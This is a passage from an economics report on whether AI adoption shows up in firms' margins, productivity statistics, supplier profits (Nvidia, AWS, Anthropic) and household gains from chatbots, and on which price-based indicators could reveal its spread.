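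Yotzov and colleagues published their results in February 2026, so the answers describe the years before companies began using AI agents on a large scale. The 1.5 hours also covers only the executives' own use, and a programmer or call-centre worker may use AI all day. An executive may not notice a gain of half a percent, so "no effect" could include some small gains. These are reasons to expect higher figures in later surveys, but this survey still isn't evidence of large savings. The simplest explanation for flat margins at most companies up to the end of 2025 is that they had hardly begun to use AI. Syverson concludes that AI had "remarkably little employment effect" in its first couple of years, citing a survey of corporate executives by Salome Baslandze and colleagues among other studies.

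Workers report much bigger savings. In a 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI, 42% of about 12,000 frontline employees said that regular use saved them eight hours a week (Rogelberg). Most had received little or no guidance on what to do with that time, and half were not spending it on more strategic work. If staff finish early but their employer pays the same wages for the same output, the workers keep the gain as an easier week, and neither margins nor prices change.

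JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors in February that 150,000 of the bank's staff use its own AI system weekly and think it saves each of them four hours a week (JPMorganChase, *2026 Company Update*, 2026). If they are right, the total is 600,000 hours a week, the work of 15,000 full-time employees, or nearly 5% of the bank's workforce. The bank leaves these hours out when it calculates its return on AI, because it has not seen them reduce headcount. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, so the true figure could be much smaller.

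Some companies have had to add staff to make AI work. Ford hired 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, to train junior colleagues and reprogram AI tools that were not working as intended. The hiring could be part of the reorganisation phase of the J-curve, or a sign that AI adoption is failing.

### The newest productivity figures

American productivity has grown faster since the pandemic, but AI is a poor explanation for the timing. In a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Syverson puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022. The acceleration began when AI investment was still tiny, and it coincided with a wave of job changes and new businesses. He thinks AI may be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

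Output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3%. Over the full year, nonfarm productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the previous three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6% a year. That is no faster than the trend since 2022, and slower than the 2.7% that Brynjolfsson calculated for 2025 and took as a sign that companies were starting to benefit from AI.

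A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis report from November 2025 found that productivity had grown 1.9% more in total since late 2022 than it otherwise would have. This is probably the same acceleration measured another way, since an extra 0.7 points a year adds up to about 1.9% in less than three years. The report should therefore not count as a second piece of evidence for AI.

If AI were behind the acceleration, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. Syverson tested this with the Census Bureau's 2025 survey of AI use by businesses, comparing each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Information, finance and professional services used AI most, and mining, construction, hotels and restaurants used it least. Sectors that used AI more tended to speed up more, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Retail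 weakened it, because its productivity grew much faster even though retailers used little AI. Without retail, the relationship was more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that leaving out one sector puts him on "thin statistical ice". Most of 2019–25 also came before the current AI tools existed, so even a strong relationship could reflect something else about these industries, such as how easily their staff worked from home.

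Syverson also notes that the faster growth since 2022 appears in total factor productivity. This weakens Slok's evidence from the San Francisco Fed, though the two results may differ because the Fed's estimate adjusts for how intensively firms work or because they cover different periods. Neither finding shows whether AI is the cause. Even if AI had caused the whole acceleration of 0.7 points a year, margins would eventually rise by only about 0.3 points under Nordhaus's formula.

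### What JPMorgan has saved and what Dimon expects

JPMorgan is the best-documented case of a large adopter that says AI is cutting its costs. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2025 that the bank was spending $2 billion a year to develop AI and saving about the same amount (Bloomberg's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Says AI Cost Savings Now Match Money Spent* (2025)). The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs* reports that by July 2026 AI had cut jobs by 30% to 40% in some parts of the bank, although Dimon said the bank had offered most of those employees other positions.

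AI is clearly effective in those units, and so far its sellers are not taking the savings. Jeremy Barnum, the bank's finance chief, said the cost of running AI models would remain trivial through the end of 2026, though he expected it to grow quickly.

The savings are still too small to see in JPMorgan's profits. They come to $2 billion a year, while the bank earned more than $21 billion in the second quarter alone. That profit was 41% higher than a year earlier, mainly because of the Visa gain and a 30% rise in investment banking fees. JPMorgan also planned to spend $9 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, on technology, branches, staff and taking over Apple's credit card. Dimon told analysts in January that a manufacturer can spread the cost of a new plant over twenty years, whereas a bank expenses much of its investment immediately (AlphaStreet). A bank that is still investing will therefore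 look less profitable than it is, as in the J-curve.

Dimon expects customers to get the gain in the end. On the January call he told analysts that a bank can't "build three points of margin and get to keep it". In July he said that "what always happens is the benefit accrues to the customer", because other banks are doing the same thing (AllMind, *Q2 2026 JPMorgan Chase & Co Earnings Call*). He added that if banks kept what technology saved them, computers would already have given JPMorgan a margin of 80%. His view contradicts Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast that AI could add four points to the net margins of the 500 largest listed American companies over ten years (Wighton (2026), in *Will the future of AI boost profits*).

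Dimon had reasons to predict that his shareholders won't keep the gain, which makes the prediction less believable than it sounds. Mike Mayo, a bank analyst at Wells Fargo, was pressing him to justify the extra $9 billion, and saying that the bank must spend to keep up lowers the returns investors will expect. Banks also faced a proposal to cap credit-card interest rates. On the same call, Barnum argued that a cap would only make banks lend less, because competition already holds their profit margins on cards as low as they can go. The claim that competition passes every saving to customers also supports the case against price controls.

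Dimon's best evidence is a historical example he gave investors in February. He said a share trade once took five days and cost 25 cents (he seems to mean per share), and now takes seconds and costs less than a penny. The price did fall, and customers got most of the savings. But technology was only part of the cause, because regulators abolished fixed brokerage commissions in 1975 and new online brokers then undercut the old firms. Competition may pass on much less in parts of banking where customers rarely compare prices, such as the interest on ordinary savings accounts.

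Mayo thinks that AI could become merely a cost of staying in business in three to five years, but Wighton describes a much slower case, the *Engels Pause*, named after Friedrich Engels. From 1790 to 1840, industrial wages in Britain stagnated while machines raised productivity, and the rate of return on capital doubled. Electricity's boost to profits a century later was patchier and mostly faded sooner.

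All of these statements about AI are forecasts, and none identifies a fee or an interest rate that AI has already lowered. Firmer evidence that companies are passing savings on to customers would come from those that sell work by contract to other businesses, such as auditors, law firms and outsourcing companies. A renewal signed at a lower price for the same work is evidence of a price cut. Clients' demands for lower prices and suppliers' promises to share savings are weaker evidence, because they may not change what the client is charged.

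### Which situation fits each industry

The table applies the four situations from the start of the report to the industries with some 2026 evidence. Except for the bank, the AI use in the second column comes from Syverson's comparison and Slok's June list of sectors where he expects slow adoption.

| Industry | AI use and savings | Margins | Situation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | High use; JPMorgan saves about $2 billion a year | Record profits, mostly for other reasons | AI is strong in some units; too early to see who keeps the gain |
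| Professional services | Among the highest use | Mostly unpublished | Unclear |
| Retail | Low use, but fast productivity growth | Flat | AI hardly used |
| Health care | Slow adoption | Halved since 2015 | AI hardly used |
| Construction and mining | Among the lowest use | Follow the business cycle and commodity prices | AI hardly used |

Slok's reading is therefore right for much of the economy, if "weak" means that firms hardly use AI. The evidence for this comes from the figures on use. Margins add little evidence, and in some industries they are misleading. Health care margins, for example, started falling years before generative AI, so they would not be evidence about it even if hospitals and insurers had adopted it quickly.

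Retail shows most clearly why margins are a poor measure of productivity. Its output per hour grew much faster after 2019 than before, while the margins of the consumer companies in Slok's charts stayed near 6% and 8%. The two sets of data do not match exactly, because Slok's sectors include manufacturers as well as shops, but the margins alone would still have given no sign of retail's faster growth. AI is unlikely to have caused that growth, since retailers use little of it. The pattern looks more like the one from the scanner and Walmart years.

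Professional services matter most for the dispute because they use AI heavily and sell what current models do best, but they are also the hardest to judge. Most large law and accounting firms are partnerships, which are not in the S&P 500 and often do not publish comparable profits. If AI had already halved the cost of drafting contracts, neither Slok's margins nor JPMorgan's earnings calls would show it, whether partners kept the saving as income or clients received it through lower bills.

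Slok says that software companies can build AI into their products and work almost overnight, so they should show its effects first. But many of them sell AI as well as use it, so a rise in their margins could mean that their programmers are producing more or that their customers are paying extra for AI features that save them nothing.

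## How much of the gain goes to AI sellers and to households directly?

A business that uses AI usually pays a model developer, such as Anthropic. The developer rents computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, which buy chips from makers such as Nvidia. In autumn 2026 Nvidia kept more than half of its revenue as profit, while Anthropic made a small operating loss.

### Profits along the supply chain

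| Company | What it sells | Quarter ended | Revenue | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | 25 October | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion, after tax | 56% |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | 30 September | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion, before interest and tax | 39% |
| Anthropic | AI models | 30 September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion, before interest and tax | −3% |

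Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so it charged about four times the direct cost of what it sold. It expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the next quarter (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)).

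Nvidia earns this profit when companies build data centres, whether or not anyone later uses them productively. The makers of Burlington's looms were also paid, although the looms did little for Burlington's shareholders. Nvidia's data centre sales in one quarter were more than six times Anthropic's revenue. They were also equal to nearly two-thirds of the $168 billion that businesses spent on all cloud infrastructure services, a figure from Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*. Chips last several years, so customers need not recover a quarter's spending within that quarter. But most of Nvidia's profit depends on its customers' forecasts of future demand.

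Cloud companies earn money when customers use their services, and as Amazon's cloud business grew, its operating margin rose from about 34% to 39% in a year. Over the same twelve months, however, Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more cash than its operations brought in, mainly because of AI investment, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

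The two facts are compatible because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. If a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years, it records a cost of $10 billion in the first year, while a seller with Nvidia's margin immediately records a profit of about $34 billion. If the chips are out of date after three years, the true yearly cost was $20 billion and the cloud company's early profits were too high. A building boom raises the combined profits of AI sellers for a while, and this probably accounts for some of the record corporate profits in the national accounts.

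Anthropic's stock-market filing is better evidence about the profit from AI use itself. In late 2025 the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that in the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion against computing costs of $5.6 billion and made its first operating profit, $974 million.

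Anthropic lost $567 million in the next quarter. It blamed computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

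Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but almost all of it came from a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments it had sold to investors. A rise in Anthropic's value can therefore appear as a loss in its own accounts and a gain in an investor's. Amazon, for example, recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the third quarter of 2025. Neither the loss nor the gain is evidence of how useful the company's models are.

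Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its computing and infrastructure expense, down from 2.08 times. Sacra, a research firm, warns against reading this ratio as a gross margin, because the expense covers more than answering customers' requests. It is hard to say what Anthropic would earn if it stopped developing new models, since it would soon lose customers to companies that kept developing them.

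Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time. If demand slows, Anthropic will still owe the cloud companies and chip makers under its contracts and will bear the loss. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that its yearly revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments.

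### Why bills rise while prices fall

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. A rate of 13-fold a year would give only a 47-fold fall over 18 months, so the speed varies a great deal between tests.

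The price cuts that sellers announced in 2026 were much smaller. Google lowered its cheapest AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June and its most expensive from $250 to $200 in May, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). New model prices and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, only 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. Most customers probably prefer the newest model to a cheaper old one, so they pay a similar amount for each piece of text it handles and get better work. The large price falls matter most to firms with simple tasks, such as sorting emails, that an older or smaller model already does well.

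Developers charge businesses by the *token*, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Suppose a law firm pays $10 per million tokens. A lawyer's question that uses 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents. A year later, the price is $2 per million, and the lawyer asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, to review 300 contracts. The agent uses 5 million tokens, which cost $10. The bill for one request has risen 500-fold even though the price per token has fallen by 80%.

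Total spending on AI rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier, while prices fell. A rising AI bill is therefore poor evidence that sellers are taking a larger part of the gain. If a $10 AI contract review replaces $400 of a junior lawyer's time, the firm saves $390. If nobody would have read the contracts otherwise, the firm spends $10 more, and the gain is fewer missed clauses, a benefit its clients may receive without paying for it.

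Some buyers pay far less than list price. PYMNTS cites an estimate that heavy users of Anthropic's $200-a-month plan for programmers consume $600 to $1,500 worth of computing at the list prices that businesses pay. Anthropic loses money on the $600 user only if serving customers costs more than a third of list price, and on the $1,500 user only if it costs more than 13%.

### Will sellers keep the gain?

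Smith (2025) argued in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?* that competition between AI companies would limit their profits, and that investors already expected this. In August 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion, while Nvidia was worth about $4.5 trillion. Investors have since become more hopeful about AI developers. According to Tully, Anthropic alone expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion at its stock market listing.

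Evidence of competition has strengthened, though. Martindale (2026), in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, described crashing token prices in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth mainly to a period when its models had lost ground to OpenAI's.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in the National Bureau of Economic Research chapter *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study what happens if one seller controls AI. They assume the country imports AI, so the seller's profits leave the economy. The seller can charge a *usage fee* for each unit of work or an *access fee* for using AI at all. A usage fee raises adopters' marginal cost, which keeps their prices high. An access fee raises their fixed costs, so the market supports fewer firms and products. A monopolist typically charges both fees, and if a regulator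 caps one, the seller raises the other.

For the earlier example of four firms that save $9 a unit, the table shows the highest fee of each kind that all four would pay.

| | Price | Profit per firm | AI seller's yearly fees | Customers' yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100.00 | $100,000 | none | none |
| AI is almost free | $92.80 | $139,000 | almost none | $314,000 |
| Usage fee of $9 a unit | $100.00 | $100,000 | $360,000 | none |
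| Access fee of $118,000 a firm | $92.80 | $21,000 | $472,000 | $314,000 |

A firm will pay up to $118,000 for access to AI because it would earn only $21,000 if it were the last one without it. Paying that much leaves it with the same $21,000, and its net margin falls from 10% to about 2%. Customers still get the lower price, at least until some of the four firms close because $21,000 does not cover their office costs. If the seller charges a usage fee instead, it takes the whole saving and customers get nothing. An economist looking only at adopters' margins would see no change under the usage fee and a sharp fall under the access fee, even though the technology is equally good in both cases.

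Athey and Scott Morton add that workers who lose their jobs to AI limit the usage fees its seller can charge. These workers will accept lower pay elsewhere, so the seller has to keep its fee low enough to compete with the cost of hiring them. AI can lower these workers' wages while the seller's fees keep the prices they pay as consumers from falling.

Lerner's Rule, which rearranges the markup formula from the demand approach, gives a seller's most profitable price:

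(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

P is the price, MC is marginal cost and ε is again the elasticity of demand. If a task costs $10 to run and ε is 2, the most profitable price is $20. If good substitutes raise ε to 10, that price falls to $11.11. Using Nvidia's gross margin for the left-hand side gives an elasticity of only about 1.3. This estimate is rough, because gross margin is based on direct cost rather than marginal cost and chips have been scarce, but few sellers face demand that responds so little to price.

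Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask what price an AI monopolist should charge if it cares about more than profit. They replace the 1 in Lerner's Rule with a number that is 1 for a firm interested only in profit and 0 for one interested only in economic efficiency. At 0.5, the $20 task would cost $13.33. Concern for protecting jobs raises the number and can push it above 1 in the short run. They estimated prices for an AI that does the work of each of 525 occupations at half the cost of labour. In every case the gain in efficiency outweighed the harm to the distribution of income, so they advise socially minded firms to price closer to marginal cost, except perhaps in the very short run.

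Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, which is legally a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects. That duty does not set a price, and Anthropic, with $895 billion of commitments, has strong reasons to charge what it can. Rivals' prices seem a more dependable limit on what it charges.

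Judging by the 2026 figures, AI developers face real competition and Nvidia faces much less. Shipping lines also earned a high margin in 2022, 36%, when ships were scarce, but lost most of it a year later. Nvidia's margin may last longer because a chip design is harder to copy than a ship, but its customers have a strong incentive to find substitutes.

### When cheaper computing hurts adopters

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) shows that firms adopting AI can be worse off when computing gets cheaper. In its model, two competing firms, such as makers of AI legal assistants, buy from one AI provider. Each firm pays the provider for *fine-tuning* (training a ready-made model further on the firm's own data) and pays again each time a customer uses the product. Preparing the data is also expensive. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours on about 30,000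 legal questions.

When computing gets cheaper, the provider lowers the price of fine-tuning. Two competing firms both buy more of it to improve their products, so neither pulls ahead, and both spend more on fine-tuning and data. Better products attract more use, which lets the provider raise its fee per use. Consumers get a better product and the provider earns more, but the firms may end up worse off.

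The firms lose from a lower computing price only when computing is expensive to begin with. They do little fine-tuning then, so the lower price saves them less than competing on quality costs them. The table applies the model's equations to one set of assumptions, in which price competition, quality competition and the cost of preparing data are all set to 1 and the original model's base quality is 0. Each result is an index that starts at 100.

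| Computing cost | Each firm's profit | Provider's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 97 | 106 | 112 |
| 1 | 101 | 120 | 143 |

When the cost falls from 10 to 4, each firm earns about 14 points more from its customers but spends 11 points more on fine-tuning and 5 more on preparing data, so its profit falls slightly. When the cost falls to 1, its profit only returns to where it started, while consumers are 43% better off.

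The loss in this example is small, and the model leaves out competition between providers, which would keep fees down. The more important result is that the two firms, which depend entirely on AI, would report almost the same profit throughout, even though computing costs fall by 90% and product quality improves.

### What households gain from chatbots

Households also gain from AI directly, by using chatbots themselves. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) put this gain at $97 billion for American adults in 2024. They multiplied the average amount users wanted to give up the tools for a month, about $98, by 82 million users and 12 months. In their March 2026 survey with colleagues, the average was 27% higher, at $124.50, and there were 40% more users, which raised the total to $172 billion.

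The average is the area under the demand curve, which plots the share of people who refuse each payment. In the table, the shares at $11 and $500 come from the 2026 survey, and the two between them are made up to complete the example.

| Payment offered | Share who refuse | Average share since the last row | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | | |
| $11 | 50% | 75% | $8.25 |
| $100 | 30% | 40% | $35.60 |
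| $250 | 20% | 25% | $37.50 |
| $500 | 12% | 16% | $40.00 |

Between $100 and $250, for instance, an average of 25% of users refuse, so that step contributes 25% of $150, or $37.50. The four steps total $121 a month, close to the published $124.50.

The 12% who refuse $500 account for at least $60, or almost half, of that average. The choices were hypothetical, so the estimate depends heavily on whether these people would really turn down the money. If half of them would have accepted $11, the average would drop to about $95 and the yearly total to $131 billion. The estimate could also be too low, since some people might realize how much they rely on a chatbot only after a week without one.

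People can also demand more money to give something up than they would ever pay for it. Free versions are good enough for many users, and PYMNTS reports that growth in paying subscribers has slowed. No single developer could collect the $124.50, because the survey question was about losing every chatbot, and a user who lost only one would switch to another.

Some of the value people place on chatbots comes from using them at work. Suppose a bookkeeper wants $300 to give up her chatbot because it saves her ten hours a month at the office. If she spends those hours on more work for her employer, the employer receives the gain. It may already appear in the firm's output or its customers' bills, so adding it to the household total could count it twice. If she goes home early instead, the gain is hers, but it belongs with the gains to workers rather than consumers.

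The sample adds further uncertainty. Each respondent saw only one amount, so only a fraction of the 2,000 saw a large offer. If 100 users saw the $500 offer and 12 refused, the true share could easily be anywhere from 6% to 18% because of sampling error alone. The number of users is also an extrapolation, and people who answer online surveys may be more likely than others to use AI. With 90 million users instead of 115 million, the same average would give a total of $134 billion a year.

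## Which indicators would show AI spreading when competition lowers prices?

When competition leads a firm to pass a saving on to customers, its margin stays about the same, but its price falls relative to the prices of its inputs, such as labour and materials. Economists can calculate productivity growth from the difference between the two price changes without knowing how much the firm produced.

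### Calculating productivity from prices

Suppose that doubling all of a firm's inputs would double its output, so its marginal cost equals its average cost per unit. Its price is then its cost per unit multiplied by its markup. Cost per unit rises when inputs become more expensive, and it falls when total factor productivity grows, because the firm needs fewer inputs for each unit. For small yearly changes:

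output price growth = input price growth − productivity growth + markup growth

Rearranging gives the measure of productivity:

productivity growth = input price growth − output price growth + markup growth

Each input's price counts in proportion to its share of the firm's costs. If wages make up 60% of costs and rise by 4%, and the prices of other inputs rise by 1.5%, input prices rise by 3% on average. If the firm raises its own price by only 1% and its markup does not change, its productivity has grown by 2%.

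The table shows four firms that each started with a price of $100, a total cost of $90 a unit and a 10% margin. Input prices rose by 3% for all of them.

| | Output price | Markup | Productivity | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | +3% | no change | no change | 10% |
| Gain goes to customers | +1% | no change | +2% | 10% |
| Firm keeps the gain | +3% | +2% | +2% | 11.8% |
| Price war without a gain | +1% | −2% | no change | 8.2% |

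An analyst needs both a firm's margin and its price to tell whether it made a productivity gain and who received it. The margin can be flat whether a firm gained nothing or passed its whole gain on to customers, and the price can fall because the firm passed on a gain or because it is in a price war. A flat margin is part of the evidence for a productivity gain if the firm's price has fallen relative to the prices of its inputs.

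A price can fall relative to other prices even when the invoiced price rises. American producer prices rose by 4.7% in the year to July 2026, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Monday Economic Report* (2026), so a service whose price rose by 2% that year became cheaper relative to most things businesses sell. Similarly, rising fuel costs masked the container's effect on ocean freight rates, even as handling became cheaper.

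Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, used similar reasoning. Wages were rising, inflation was steady and profits were healthy, so he concluded that productivity had to be growing faster than the official figures showed. His view that information technology had expanded the economy's capacity helped persuade the Fed to hold interest rates steady in 1996, despite calls to raise them, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

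Comparisons between industries support the idea that productivity gains lower prices. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) found that industries with unusually strong productivity growth, which sometimes coincided with new technologies, had lower producer price inflation than other industries. Kendrick's *Relative Changes in Productivity, Prices, and Resource Allocation* found the same pattern in much older American data. It also found little connection between an industry's productivity growth and the growth of its wages and other input prices, so buyers got lower prices while workers in the fastest-improving industries did not get unusually large raises.

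Part of the correlation between falling prices and growing productivity may come from how output is measured. Statisticians usually estimate an industry's output by dividing its revenue by its price index. If the index is mistakenly low, the industry appears to have both falling prices and growing productivity. The correlation would be more convincing in industries where statisticians count output directly.

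Economists at the Boston Fed used productivity to explain why tariffs raised American prices by less than expected in 2025. Firms facing large tariff costs kept output steady while cutting hours, according to Kitco's *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact* (2026). Labour productivity rose by 16.64% in data processing and 11.78% in motor vehicles, two of the sectors the economists highlighted, according to PYMNTS's *Boston Fed Economists Say Tariffs Not Main Cause of 2025 Inflation*. In the terms of the identity, input prices rose quickly, productivity offset much of the rise, and output prices reflected little of either change.

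This is weaker evidence about AI than it appears from the data-processing figure, because labour productivity also rises when a firm replaces staff with expensive computing. Other Fed research found that firms had passed much of the cost of tariffs on to consumers.

### Savings that other firms pass on

Businesses buy much of what heavy users of AI sell, such as legal work, software and claims processing. Households benefit only when those businesses lower their own prices.

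McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, used a version of the identity to follow such savings through the economy. They assume that price equals cost, so there is no markup term, and they measure each price relative to wages. An industry's price then falls because of its own productivity growth and lower prices from its suppliers. Across 35 industries in each of 40 countries from 1995 to 2009, an industry's own productivity growth lowered its price by an average of 1.06% a year, and cheaper inputs lowered it by 1.65%. Cheaper inputs contributed more in 64% of the industries. In China, for example, the price of electrical and optical equipment fell by about 10% a year, and cheaper inputs accounted for 6.2 percentage points of that.

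Suppose a claims-processing company uses AI to lower its price by 10% relative to wages. An insurer that spends 20% of its costs on the company can then lower its own price by 2%, even if it uses no AI. An analyst who knows what the insurer pays for claims processing will correctly conclude that the insurer's own productivity did not grow, because its average input price and its output price both fell by 2%. An analyst who assumes that the insurer's suppliers raised their prices in line with wages will credit the insurer with a 2% productivity gain that came from the claims company.

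The example also shows why comparing industries by how much AI they use can understate AI's effect on prices. Insurance would count as an industry with low AI use and falling prices, which would weaken the measured link between the two.

Industries with longer supply chains gain more from their suppliers. McNerney and colleagues define an industry's length as 1 plus the average length of its inputs, counting labour as zero, so an industry that buys only labour has a length of 1. If productivity grows by 1% a year everywhere, the price in an industry with a length of 3 should fall by 3% a year relative to wages. In the data, prices fell about 1.6 percentage points a year faster for each extra unit of length, partly because industries with longer chains also raised their own productivity faster.

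Service firms spend a larger share of their budgets on labour than manufacturers do, so their supply chains are usually shorter. An accounting firm that adopts AI gains little from its suppliers' savings, but it can pass its own savings on to every manufacturer that buys its services. Each manufacturer's prices would fall by too little to notice, because accounting is a small part of its costs.

Prices also vary for many reasons unrelated to productivity. McNerney and colleagues found that the spread among industries in average yearly price changes shrank roughly with the square root of the number of years averaged. A four-year comparison therefore has about half the noise of a one-year comparison. Price indexes are published monthly, but a few months of data are too noisy to show much about a new technology.

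### When the price index misses an improvement

The largest weakness of the price-based measure is that the price index can miss improvements in quality. Suppose a translation agency still charges $100 for a document, but AI lets it return the document in an hour instead of three days, with fewer mistakes. If customers would pay $110 for the better service, the index should fall by about 9%. But if statisticians record $100 in both years, the index won't show the gain. Dividing revenue by the index misses the gain too.

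*Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large such errors have been in American manufacturing. According to official figures, the sector's total factor productivity fell slightly between 2009 and 2023. The paper compares price indexes based on what households pay with indexes based on what producers and importers charge. Both should fall when a product improves. For televisions, the consumer index fell by 15.4% a year from 1997 to 2023, while the producer index for audio and video equipment fell by 1.1% a year. At those rates, the price of a $1,000 set would have fallen to about $750 by the producer index and to less than $20 by the consumer index.

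The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts more effort into adjusting consumer prices for quality than into adjusting producer prices. Its preferred method for fast-changing products, *hedonic adjustment*, estimates what buyers pay for each feature, such as screen size, and removes the part of a price change that comes from better features. The bureau uses it for 36 of the 273 basic categories in the consumer price index, but for only three narrow categories in the producer price index: computers, microprocessors and broadband access.

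Atalay and colleagues treated the consumer indexes as correct and recalculated productivity. They also had to correct each industry's input prices, because a factory that buys better components than the statistics record is using more inputs than the statistics show. This second correction offsets part of the first.

| Sector | Error in official productivity growth, 1997–2023 |
|---|---|
| Computers and electronic products | 5.51 points a year too low |
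| All durable goods | 1.38 points a year too low |
| Nondurable goods | 0.35 points a year too low |
| Outside manufacturing | 0.25 points a year too high |

The error in durable goods is about twice the whole acceleration in American productivity since 2022. Outside manufacturing, official productivity growth is overstated because firms there bought equipment that had improved more than the statistics showed.

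The estimates depend on the consumer indexes being right. Consumer prices include the shop's margin, so they would have fallen faster than producer prices if electronics shops had cut their margins, but Atalay and colleagues found that retailers' gross margins had risen slightly. The comparison for televisions is imperfect because the producer index also covers other equipment whose prices fell more slowly. This explains only part of the difference, because the consumer price of audio equipment still fell by 4.8% a year.

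Quality improvements from AI may be harder to measure than those in televisions, because AI's heaviest users are mostly services, and a faster reply or a better contract has no equivalent of screen size. None of the three producer categories with hedonic adjustment covers legal advice, accounting or outsourced programming. The statistics could also overstate the gain, for example if the translation agency replaces its translators with a cheap automatic service that makes more mistakes and the index treats the two services as identical.

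AI also raises some prices. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) finds that AI's effect is most visible in producer prices for goods such as semiconductors, which companies need for data centres. A boom in building data centres could therefore raise overall inflation while AI lowers the price of paperwork. For this reason, comparing an adopter's price with its own input prices is more useful than comparing periods of high and low inflation.

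### Revenue per worker and output per worker

Suppose each worker in a claims office handles 100 claims a week at $20 each, bringing in $2,000. With AI, each worker handles 125, and competition lowers the fee to $16. Revenue per worker is still $2,000, although output per worker has risen by 25%.

As with Slok's revenue figures, adjusting for inflation helps only if the index tracks the price of the firm's own product. Dividing $2,000 by an index of claims-processing prices, which fell 20%, gives the correct 25% gain. Dividing it by a general index that rose 4.7% makes the workers appear about 4.5% less productive.

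Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson showed in 2008 that this problem affects real firms. They used census records of American factories that made simple products, such as bread and ready-mixed concrete, because these records included physical quantities as well as revenue. Factories that produced more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so revenue understated how efficient they were. New factories also charged less than established ones, so revenue understated their productivity too. A new accounting firm that uses AI and charges $60 for a tax return that usually costs $100 would also look less productive than it is.

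Serdar Ozkan, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, has suggested that whatever AI makes abundant will probably also become less valuable (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Fed study*). This explains well why revenue may not rise. But the gain disappears from the productivity figures only if the price index fails to reflect the lower price, or if people have little use for the extra output.

### Eight places to look

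The table lists eight kinds of evidence. None of them depends on adopters' profits.

| Indicator | Where the data are | How soon it moves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price relative to input prices | Producer price indexes and wage data | Monthly data, but a trend takes years | Missed quality changes, price wars |
| Fee for a fixed task | Contract renewals, public procurement records | When contracts expire, often after several years | Changes in what the task includes |
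| Volume of work | Regulators, courts, trade bodies | Months to a year | Demand that grows for other reasons |
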